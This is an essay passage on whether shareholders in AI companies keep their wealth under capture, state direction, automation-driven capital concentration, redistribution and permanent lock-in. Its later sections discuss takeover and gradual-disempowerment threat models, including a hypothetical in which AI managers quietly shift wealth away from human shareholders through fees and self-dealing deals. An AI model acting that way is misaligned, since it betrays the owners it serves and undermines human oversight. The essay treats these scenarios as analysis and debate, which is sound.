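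Insiders who succeeded in seizing control might still honour the share register. One commenter imagined a board that controlled a superintelligence and had to divide up the universe. The directors might feel accountable to their shareholders and use shareholdings as a ready-made formula, but the commenter gave outcomes resembling present-day ownership a chance of only about 1% to 2%. Another participant, Tomas Bjartur, thought that conspirators would more naturally split the spoils equally among themselves, since dividing them by shareholding might reward outsiders more than anyone in the plot. Bjartur seems right about a conspiracy of engineers, but a board whose members were themselves the largest shareholders might well prefer to divide by shareholding.

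### The committee and the tycoons

In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, a small group ends up in control. The US government combines the country's leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build a superintelligence aligned to an oversight committee. The committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's specification, and all members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one member to use the AI against the rest.

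A reader told Alexander that he had always assumed the shareholders were irrelevant by the end of this story, because the committee had replaced them as a ruling class, much as barbarian lords replaced the Roman patricians. Alexander disagreed. He argued that a chief executive can't take over alone, and that once enough of the existing system has joined in, its members may keep money for the same reasons that people keep it now. He quoted a passage in which people with the right AI investments become billionaires and then trillionaires, while everyone else has enough to live on but can't afford a penthouse in Manhattan.

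That passage also supports the reader. However rich the tycoons become, they remain "below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". In this future, shares are extremely valuable, and their owners can spend freely on themselves but have no say in how the world is run.

The committee could limit what shareholders buy without interfering with their bank accounts. When AIs do nearly all the work, spending money mostly means hiring AIs, directly or indirectly, and whoever writes the AIs' specification decides which jobs they will take. A trillionaire who wanted to campaign to abolish the committee might find that no AI would write the leaflets, organise the meetings or argue the case in court, even though every payment went through normally.

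### Five forms of capture

Capture can be much milder or much harsher than this. The table ranks five forms of it by how much of their stake shareholders keep.

| Form of capture | What shareholders keep | Could an altruist spend against the rulers' wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Minority public stake | Most of their claim on profits, and the right to sell | Yes |
| State direction of a company whose shares still trade | Title and the right to sell, with profits at the state's discretion | Yes at first, with a growing risk of punishment |
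| Compensated purchase | Cash or bonds, and no part of the company's later growth | Yes, if the state pays in cash and lets it move |
| Seizure without payment | At best a legal claim in foreign courts | Only with money already out of reach |
| Command economy without markets | Nothing they can exchange for goods | No |

The order would be different if it were based on shareholders' freedom to spend. A shareholder who receives cash early, while banks and courts still work normally, can do more with it than with soaring stock if the state directs the company and watches its investors.

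### A stake for the public

American politicians and executives openly discussed the mildest form in 2026. On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, saw this as an endorsement of an idea that Senator Bernie Sanders had put forward days earlier. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Altman floated a smaller stake, with leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (state-owned investment funds).

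Sanders wants ten times as much. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* he argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit everybody. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock to a sovereign wealth fund. The fund could make annual payments to Americans, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. His announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, implies that he values the companies at about $14 trillion in total.

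If a company paid by issuing new shares to the fund, a 5% public stake would cut a 1% holding to 0.95%, and a 50% stake would cut it to 0.5%. Unlike the buyers in Anthropic's flotation, the fund would pay nothing for its shares, so existing holders would lose that part of their wealth, but they could do as they liked with the rest. If the company's value then grew a hundredfold, a holding that the Sanders tax had halved would still be worth fifty times what it was before the tax.

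A public stake might make seizure less likely. If millions of citizens received a yearly payment from the fund, they would have a reason to want dividends paid and share registers honoured. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may also want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

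But a stake can also give a government influence over a company. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so the commission's independence would depend on Congress remaining independent of the president. At Anthropic its votes would have little effect, because the founders' single share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. The law would have to override the share classes to give the commission a real veto, and a later government could use the same power for its own purposes.

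### Direction without taking a share

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a state can put heavy pressure on an AI company without interfering with its shares. Anthropic had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

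On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions on its services, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

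A designation lowers the value of shares by driving customers away, while compulsion could leave the company busy and profitable but under government orders. The government can do either without buying or confiscating any stock, and a shareholder vote would make no difference.

Hegseth chose the designation. He and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different statutes, and the results conflict.

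In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the statute it relied on. She noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, produced only after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged, and that officials had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other opaque AI model.

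The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

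The April order may matter more to shareholders than either final ruling. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the judges still found that harm small compared with the needs of a government at war. The AI transition could easily produce emergencies that look more serious, and it could move faster than the courts. Anthropic waited six months after Trump's announcement for its judgment in California, and an intelligence explosion might take less time than that.

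According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see directly how the Pentagon uses the version of Claude built for it, and has no technical means of enforcing its restrictions there. Those restrictions exist only in the contract. A government that broke its contracts could therefore use the models it already had as it wished, while Anthropic's shares went on trading.

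None of this ruined the shareholders. Less than nine months after the designation, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Opposing the government also remained possible and respectable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, from employees of OpenAI and Google, and from a group of investors that included the Nathan Cummings Foundation, a charity. An altruist could have sold some Anthropic stock to pay for such a brief. But Lin found that the government had set out to make a public example of a critic, and a government willing to do that to a company might also do it to a donor.

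China has taken state direction further. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. Shares in Alibaba, the internet company Ma also founded, kept trading. In 2021 Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan, then about $15 billion, to the government's campaign for "common prosperity". Its investors still owned their shares and could sell them, but the company was now spending some of their money on the state's priorities.

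### Purchase, seizure and the end of markets

A government that wanted complete control could buy the company. At Anthropic's flotation price, the owner of 1% would receive about $15 billion. The owner would do worse if the sale came before a period of rapid growth. If world wealth grew tenfold after the sale and the owner kept the money in bonds paying ordinary interest, their share of that wealth would fall to roughly a tenth of what it had been. They could avoid most of that loss by buying assets that grew as fast as world wealth, such as land or power stations, unless the state had bought those too.

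The form of payment matters as much as the price. When Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, it compensated the owners in government stock. Owners paid this way still depend on the government that took their property, because it can stop the interest, tax it or let inflation erode its value. Cash in a foreign account is much safer for anyone who means to oppose that government. A state might also take only the shares that carry control instead of buying the whole company, as in the manoeuvre Porcaro describes.

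Russia's treatment of the oil company Yukos shows how a government can take a company from its shareholders. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had funded opposition parties. Police arrested him in 2003, the tax authorities sent the company enormous bills, and a state-owned rival acquired its largest production unit. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the main shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay. After his release, Khodorkovsky continued to support the opposition from exile with money he had kept abroad.

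His example is less reassuring for the AI transition. He needed a foreign country to shelter him, and the shareholders needed foreign courts willing to pursue Russian assets. If one government had a decisive lead in AI, other countries might not dare to do either. If that government ruled everywhere, there would be no foreign country or court to turn to, and if it made its rule permanent, there would be no later government to return the property.

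A regime that seized AI companies might still leave ordinary markets alone. If it instead imposed a command economy, it would allocate energy, housing and AI labour directly. Soviet factories with money in the bank could still be unable to buy steel, because they also needed an official allocation. Shareholders with intact accounts could likewise be unable to buy these goods and services.

Authoritarian governments have often kept markets, or brought them back, because central planners could not gather and use enough information to run an economy well. Rulers advised by superhuman planners might no longer have that problem. They might still keep markets out of habit or to please their supporters. If they didn't, an altruist who wanted resources would have to ask the rulers for them, and owning shares would not help.

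## Would shareholders keep their wealth in a world of many AI systems and many owners?

Owners as a class might keep nearly all their wealth, but people who hold shares in any one AI company have much less reason to be confident. In a multipolar outcome, nobody is strong enough to ignore shareholders' ownership rights, courts work, and people can sell what they own. Shareholders could still lose most of their share of world wealth to competitors, managers or voters without anyone breaking the law.

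The best case for owners comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work. They assume, without arguing for it, that private property survives.

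### When machines stop needing workers

Hammers and carpenters are complements. In a workshop full of idle hammers, an extra carpenter is worth a lot and another hammer adds little. Two inputs are substitutes when one can do the other's job, as a robot that needs no operator might do a carpenter's.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace workers with equipment. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. As capital accumulates, owners' share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

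Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers get 70 and owners of capital get 30. The number of workers stays fixed while the stock of capital grows. In a standard model, output is 100 × (0.3*K*^*r* + 0.7)^(1/*r*), where *K* is capital as a multiple of today's stock and *r* is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. Incomes then change as follows:

| Capital stock | Complements (elasticity 0.5) | Substitutes (elasticity 2) |
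|---|---|---|
| Today's | Owners 30, workers 70 | Owners 30, workers 70 |
| Doubled | Owners 21, workers 97 | Owners 48, workers 79 |
| A hundred times today's | Owners 0.6, workers 142 | Owners 1,110, workers 259 |

If capital and labor are complements, owners who hold a hundred times as much capital earn about a fiftieth of what they did before, because they are all competing for the same workers. If capital and labor are substitutes, the owners earn 37 times as much. Workers are better off too, but their share of total income drops from 70% to 19%.

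Trammell and Patel think capital and labour have been complements in the past. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, and they cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, at least in the United States, capital doesn't easily replace labour. They expect AI and robotics to make the two substitutes and capital's share to approach 100%.

After that, the owners who save more of their returns get ahead. Suppose two people each own $1 million and earn 10% a year. One spends 40% of the return and the other spends 10% of it. After 50 years, the first has about $18 million and the second about $74 million. Until now, newcomers could catch up with old fortunes by working or founding companies, and capital accumulation helped them by raising wages. Working and founding companies would no longer help them catch up when machines do the work and run the companies.

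Trammell and Patel conclude that the future will belong to those who start out richest, save the most, commit themselves and their heirs to saving, and take the right amount of risk. They judge the right amount by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half, this means staking a quarter of one's wealth each round, which typically grows wealth by 6% a round. Staking everything each round gives the highest average result, but the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly everything. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who is not yet among the richest to take unusually large risks because, although they will probably go bust, they have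 no other hope of catching up.

Foundations that spend slowly should do well on this account. American law generally makes them pay out 5% of their assets a year, and Trammell and Patel think that would hardly matter if returns were many times higher. That is true of a foundation's growth in dollars, but the payout would still matter to its share of world wealth. If a foundation that pays out 5% a year and an owner who spends nothing start with equal wealth and both earn a 30% return, the foundation will have less than half as much as the owner after twenty years.

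### Does capital have to take everything?

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a long way but thinks 100% requires extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, so that human labour has no comparative advantage anywhere, or capital must keep growing forever. Capital grows forever only if one more machine always earns more than investors require. Their required return has to compensate them for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year, and cover wear and obsolescence. He considers a 30% annual loss of value plausible for AI hardware because new hardware is much better each year, so investors would need a return of about 33% a year.

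In the substitutes example, the owners' share of income depends heavily on this hurdle. Suppose AI made the whole economy so productive that capital at first earned 40% a year before depreciation. In the model, that return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 12%. If investors need a 33% return, they stop adding capital when the stock is 1.8 times its starting size, and owners get 36% of income. If they need only 15%, they stop at about 87 times the starting size, and owners get 80%. If 10% is enough, they never stop, and the owners' share approaches 100%.

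Zvi Mowshowitz considers this reply irrelevant. He asks why anyone would study how readily capital replaces labour in a world where capital has already replaced all labour. If AI is better and cheaper than people at everything, Albrecht's condition of perfect substitution is nearly met, whatever happens to depreciation.

The dispute matters more to workers than to shareholders, who would do very well with 80% of the income of a vastly larger economy. Albrecht's point about obsolescence is more worrying for shareholders. A chip that loses 30% of its value each year is worth about 17% of its price after five years, so a company that owns data centres must keep spending heavily to stay competitive. Capital as a whole can take nearly all income while the capital that somebody bought in 2026 loses almost all its value.

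### How much could a surviving share grow?

Anthropic's flotation value of $1.5 trillion was about 0.3% of world wealth, which is about $500 trillion. A holder's share of world wealth would change by a factor equal to the company's final share divided by its starting share, multiplied by the fraction of the holder's original stake left after dilution.

Some donors who plan to spend heavily on AI safety guess that this sum will be very large. In one guess, AI companies go from 4% of world wealth to 60% after dilution, so the average AI investment grows 15-fold as a share of world wealth. Anthropic goes from 0.3% to 13% but issues enough new shares to halve each existing holder's percentage stake, so existing holdings grow about 22-fold by the same measure (13 ÷ 0.3 × 0.5). A $1 million holding would then be worth about $22 million if world wealth stayed the same, and about $22 billion if it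 grew a thousandfold.

Dilution of 50% is easy to imagine, since about eight more share issues the size of November's would produce it. Paying staff in shares also dilutes existing shareholders. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quotes an estimate that employees' options and stock awards amount to about 17% of Anthropic. A company whose AI did most of the work would have fewer people to pay in shares, but it might have to issue more shares to buy chips.

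The 13% is an average over very different futures. A one-in-four chance of owning 52% of the world, with nothing otherwise, gives the same average but leaves holders with nothing three times out of four. The forecast for the whole industry is also demanding. If today's AI investors hold 60% of everything, the other 40% has to cover all the world's houses, farmland, governments, other businesses and companies not yet founded. Even if they owned the entire world, their average gain would be only 25-fold.

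The same forecaster nevertheless guesses that a very aggressive investor who paid no tax could expect a 400-fold gain by choosing better investments and borrowing money. The forecaster calls this figure unstable and has not justified it in detail, and it leaves out expropriation. Readers objected that such a strategy couldn't absorb much money. A 400-fold gain on $100 billion, which is 0.02% of world wealth, would mean owning 8% of the world, and the same gain on $1 trillion would mean owning 80%. The most promising companies may not want that much capital, and outsiders may be able to buy into later ones only after most of the growth.

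### A leveraged fund in 2026

An investor who borrows to buy AI shares can lose everything even if her long-term forecast is correct. If she has $1 million, borrows another million and puts all of it into AI shares, she loses all her money if the shares halve. She would then no longer own any shares if they later rose 15-fold.

Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting that human-level AI was only years away. The fund returned 439% in the first half of the year, according to 李 in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. It had borrowed heavily, and when AI shares fell sharply in July it came under pressure to put up more collateral. Within 24 hours it sold about $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b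 hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) called the episode a major setback for Aschenbrenner, whom some had nicknamed the "Nostradamus of AI". The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

On those figures, a dollar invested at the start of January grew to about $5.39 by the end of June and was still worth $1.89 at the end of September. Anyone who invested at the end of June had 35 cents left of each dollar by the end of September and needed a 186% gain to break even.

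Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches how to donate money to benefit the far future, rejected a claim that the fund had lost nearly everything it held outside Anthropic. He pointed out that its other holdings might have tripled before they fell, so only someone who invested just before the crash would have lost nearly everything on them. The fund also kept a private stake in Anthropic of about $5 billion. But it no longer owned most of the listed shares that had made its name, so Citadel, not the fund, would gain if those shares recovered. This is one way the richest investors could pull ahead, since they can afford to wait and to buy from investors who can't.

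### Losing to customers, landowners and newcomers

Competition between AI companies protects shareholders' ownership but reduces profits, so even a shareholder who borrows nothing can do badly by owning the wrong company. Suppose an AI system costs $5 to run and does a job worth $100 to a customer. A company with no rivals can charge nearly $100. If two companies offer equally good systems, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is a little above $5, and the customer keeps almost all of the benefit.

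Trammell and Patel acknowledge in a footnote that most of the profits from a new technology have historically gone to the owners of whatever complements it. Most of the growth from railways, for example, went to people who bought and sold the goods the trains carried. Companies that build a technology tend to keep more than the average firm, so AI companies might earn a lot and still fall far short of 60% of the world.

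Some of the money that customers save will go to the owners of whatever becomes scarce next. If thinking and manufacturing become cheap, production may be limited by energy, minerals or land instead. Natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time. But they also expect it to rise to 100% if technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. In that case, people who bought land would keep their wealth longer than people who bought shares in AI companies, unless the companies had bought the land first. Some land is still cheap enough that $411,000, the price of a median American house, buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

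New companies also threaten shareholders' wealth. A significant part of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand quickly by taking customers from older ones, at a stage when ordinary investors usually can't buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If a tenth of all business wealth moved each year to new companies that existing shareholders couldn't invest in, their share of business wealth would fall to 35% of its original level after ten years.

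AI might instead put an end to upstarts. Money alone has often failed to buy talent. Samuel Langley had far more funding than the Wright brothers and still lost the race to build an aeroplane. But anyone who pays for the chips can copy an AI researcher, which they can't do with a brilliant human, and investors could start hundreds of AI-run companies without finding any founders. People with ideas but no capital would lose their main way of overtaking those who already have capital.

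AI that could replace human talent would entrench owners as a group, but it would offer little protection to shareholders in a particular firm. Google had the chips, the data, the cash and the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it with human talent. AI would let Google buy equivalent talent, but every other rich company could buy it too.

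### Owners who cannot follow their managers

Shareholders leave nearly all decisions to other people, and rely on directors, auditors and analysts to notice when those people serve themselves. If AI systems ran companies too fast and in ways too complex for any human to follow, shareholders would depend on other AI systems to monitor them. Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel make several unstated assumptions, including that people will keep making sensible investment decisions when AIs far outmatch them. Trammell and Patel do say that everyone with the same budget will be able to buy equally good AI advice. But clients would also need to know that their adviser was working for them.

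Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a related objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He argued that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital that outsiders struggle to value, so no index fund can hold a share of everything. Because AIs would understand these assets better than people do, he expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel use the same kind of information gap to explain why rich investors outperform poor ones, since only the rich can afford to examine a private company properly. Kulveit's argument puts all humans in the position of small investors relative to AIs.

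AI managers could shift wealth away from human shareholders without stealing it, by awarding themselves generous fees, selling new shares cheaply to firms run by similar systems, or buying supplies from those firms at high prices. Suppose capital managed for AIs doubles each year, while capital managed for humans grows by only 90%. The humans would feel very rich, but their wealth relative to the AIs' would fall to 36% of its starting level after twenty years and to less than 1% after a century.

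Shareholders could defend themselves by hiring AI auditors built by rival companies, or by insisting on cash dividends, which are harder to fake than reported profits. Both defences require a board that shareholders can influence, and Anthropic's public shareholders could not replace the company's board.

### How much would voters take?

Trammell and Patel recommend taxing the fortunes they expect to grow, through a steep, progressive tax on capital coordinated between countries. They think full automation would make this tax easier to justify. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage work and enterprise, which would be unnecessary if machines did everything. Voters also tend to think of inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

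Mowshowitz expects that people would redistribute wealth on a massive scale, and might confiscate the largest fortunes, if they kept democratic control as inequality became extreme. He doesn't think they would have to, because if the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today, and a small tax could make every human rich by present standards. Mowshowitz would be content to live very well while somebody else owned far more, but Patel objects to the inequality itself. How much shareholders keep would therefore depend on whether voters are satisfied with living well themselves or also want to prevent extreme inequality.

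Owners might be able to move their capital out of reach of taxes. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the country with the lower tax would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade, but if capital earns 100%, this would take less than a year. Robot factories that needed no local workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. A tax haven could also grow so quickly that other countries no longer dared to punish it.

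Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax would fail to help workers, because savers could avoid it by saving less. If they require a 5% return after tax and the tax takes half, an investment has to earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds projects that would earn 7%. With less capital, workers produce less and their wages fall. In the long run, people deciding whether to save can avoid the tax this way, but that doesn't help someone who already owns AI shares when the tax takes effect. A levy on existing stock, such as the one-time 50% tax in the Sanders bill, would affect those shareholders however little they saved the following year.

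### Would the state still need its citizens?

Shareholders need a government that enforces property rights, and people who rely on redistribution need one that answers to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, raises the possibility that humans lose control of both markets and states without any AI seizing power. Once AIs could do most tasks better than people, demand for human work would collapse. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. As AIs made more of the decisions and controlled more of the money, markets would increasingly cater to them.

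In his comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit adds that states would stop needing human officials, soldiers and police at about the same time as human workers, and that revolts and elections would lose their force too. If he is right, human shareholders would have no special protection. They would own a great deal of property but play a shrinking part in the institutions that defend it.

Trammell and Patel suggested that ordinary people might keep some power even when they were no longer needed to make anything, because they could still destroy things, for instance with engineered viruses. Kulveit replies that viruses threaten humans much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state that did fear them would also have a reason to reduce or confine its population. His reply is persuasive, and an investor would be unwise to value shares on the assumption that the threat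 of engineered viruses will protect property.

Goldstein and Salib give the fullest answer to this pessimism in *Liberalism Forever*, which defends markets and democracy as the right institutions for the far future. They compare today's forecasts with Marx's. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but voters, courts and markets adapted in ways he had not foreseen. Goldstein and Salib expect similar adaptation to AI. They think voters who lose their wages will demand redistribution, and companies will still make what humans want because the people who receive the money will still be their main customers.

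They also dispute the comparison between an AI-funded state and a Gulf oil state. That comparison draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi, who described countries that live mainly on income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. If private citizens owned the AIs, a government would depend on their taxes. The owners could refuse to pay, or threaten to halt production, much as workers can strike today.

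That threat depends on the owners' control of their machines. If a government could order data centres to keep running, and had AI systems to operate them and robots to guard them, an owners' strike would achieve nothing. Goldstein and Salib's argument works best when several companies, with systems that obey them, face a state that can't run those systems alone. This fairly describes the start of a multipolar outcome, but Kulveit worries that it might not last.

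Even if Goldstein and Salib are right that citizens would be safe, shareholders might do badly. They consider a world in which one private company owns all the AI labour, and conclude that a democracy could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds, because a leader needs a majority and the owners would be a tiny minority. They regard this arrangement as stable, and as a reason for confidence that AI wouldn't disempower ordinary people. But if voters chose expropriation, even investors who had picked the winning company would lose their shares.

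Their reassurance about monopolies has a similar drawback for shareholders. They argue that early advantages don't last, since neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, and a government broke up Standard Oil when it grew too powerful. An AI company might also lose its lead or be broken up. But a breakup can be much better for shareholders than confiscation. Standard Oil's owners received stock in its successors, the stock soared, and John D. Rockefeller became richer than before.

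Broad ownership would make confiscation less attractive. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. A majority of voters could therefore gain from seizing most shares and dividing them equally, and full automation would give them less reason to fear the consequences.

Owners might try to protect their wealth by giving up a large part of it. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces a revolution. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know that it will break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then set the tax themselves. AI shareholders would instead need a promise from voters. They might accept a heavy tax if voters agreed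 never to take the rest, but a later majority could break the agreement unless both sides found a way to make it permanent.

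## What happens to shares if the long-run future is settled early?

Voters and shareholders can't make a permanent bargain today, because a later government can always break it. Advanced AI might make permanent bargains possible. The value of AI shares would then depend on the terms people chose to make permanent. Those terms could give shareholders a protected claim on other galaxies or leave them with nothing.

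### How AI could make an arrangement permanent

Regimes usually end because the rulers die, their successors want something else, or soldiers and officials stop obeying. AI could remove all three causes. AI enforcers would not age or retire, and rulers who had trained them to be loyal would have little reason to fear a mutiny. Judges reinterpret a constitution over generations. A government could prevent similar drift in its goals by keeping an exact copy of an AI it trusted, consulting it on every new case and testing each later system against it.

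An arrangement can last forever without being perfectly stable from the start. If a government has a 10% chance of losing power in each century, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 35%, and its chance of lasting five thousand is about 0.5%. But if it uses each century to halve the risk for the next one, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. *Better Futures*, Forethought's series of essays on the long-run future, calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

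Ownership in space could also become permanent, because nobody may be able to dislodge whoever arrives first. This could happen quickly. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calculates that if a colony of a million tonnes doubled in size every month by building copies of its own machines, it would be big enough to take Mercury apart in about four years. The calculation ignores some practical limits, such as getting rid of waste heat, but even a much slower colony could claim most of the solar system within a human lifetime.

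It is unclear who may own what such a colony takes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about how its principles apply to mining, according to The Space Review. Some, including the United States, Luxembourg and Japan, have passed their own mining laws. On the night of the November 2026 midterm elections, President Trump went further and asserted a right to settle the solar system under American law (Dinner, 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). No proclamation can bind anyone for eternity, but a country with self-replicating factories in space and AI to guard them might be able to keep what it took.

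### Three settlements and their effect on shareholders

Shareholders would do best if a settlement protected existing property forever. If all owners then earned the same return, someone who owned a hundred-thousandth of the world's wealth would still own a hundred-thousandth a million years later. Scott Alexander writes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that, even if the poor lived like kings, it might "feel weird and bad" for "a small number of immortal trillionaires" to control most of the universe's resources. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI could amplify today's imbalances of power and then make them permanent, partly because radical measures to equalise wealth are unlikely.

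Even this settlement would protect only a shareholder's title, and not the company's profits, unless it also put an end to competition.

A settlement that gave every person an equal portion would make shares irrelevant. The owner of 1% of Anthropic now has about 0.003% of world wealth. An equal division among eight billion people would reduce that fraction by a factor of about 240,000. Everyone, including the owner, might still be extremely rich by today's standards.

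Or a ruling group could fix its own values and commit all resources to them. Suppose a group that had captured a state decided that every star within reach should serve its religion. It could leave the stock exchange open, and shareholders could go on buying houses and holidays. But they could not buy stars, and a donor who cared about the rest of the universe would have nothing to fund there. Shareholders might not notice at first, because their shares would trade just as they would under a settlement that protected property.

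### Would a benevolent AI leave wealth where it found it?

People who expect to own galaxies usually assume that the AI will be aligned, since a misaligned one would probably ignore them. Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that this assumption doesn't help them. An AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no obvious reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. To do so, it would have to believe that an early employee of an AI company should control thousands of galaxies and a nurse almost none, because of what each owned in the 2020s.

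The usual defence of unequal wealth, that it encourages work and enterprise, would no longer apply. Shareholders could still argue that they bought their shares under rules that promised them the proceeds. A benevolent AI might respect that promise and still redistribute nearly everything. It could give shareholders all they had reasonably hoped to buy on Earth and divide the galaxies by some other rule, since hardly anyone who bought stock in 2026 expected to own galaxies.

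Alexander replied that such an AI is possible but very hard to build. Current alignment research isn't aimed at it, and companies have no reason to stop training models to follow specifications that require them to obey the law, including property law. If he is right, shareholders will keep their wealth because nobody has built an AI that would question it.

A benevolent AI might also consult people instead of imposing its own idea of fairness. Under an old proposal called "coherent extrapolated volition", it would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, wherever their wishes agreed. Shareholders' claims would then depend on whether humanity, after long reflection, would endorse the way shares were distributed in the 2020s.

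### Everyone gets a ticket

The most detailed published plan for such a settlement is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

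Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s the two governments hold AI at about the level of the most capable humans while millions or billions of copies work on alignment. Around 2040, once everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over the use of force. A president can still set policy but cannot launch nuclear missiles against the AIs' judgement. These AIs could also stop anyone from overturning a division of property by force.

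The plan for dividing the galaxies is in an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. Alexander says the team kept it out of the main text because descriptions of galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington.

In *AI 2040*, everyone receives a ticket to part of the reachable universe, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the whole. People can keep their tickets or sell them for assets on Earth, and rules against slavery and torture apply everywhere. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, and releasing the resources gradually, with 10% now, another 10% in a century, and another 10% in a millennium. The epilogue mentions a plan to give 10% to people who behaved altruistically. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that it would mostly be right to hand such questions to the AIs, and that the team wanted to sketch what the answers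 might look like.

The division would start out equal but might not stay that way, because anyone who had become rich from AI shares could buy other people's tickets. If all the tickets together were worth as much as all other wealth, someone who owned 0.003% of that other wealth could afford about 240,000 tickets.

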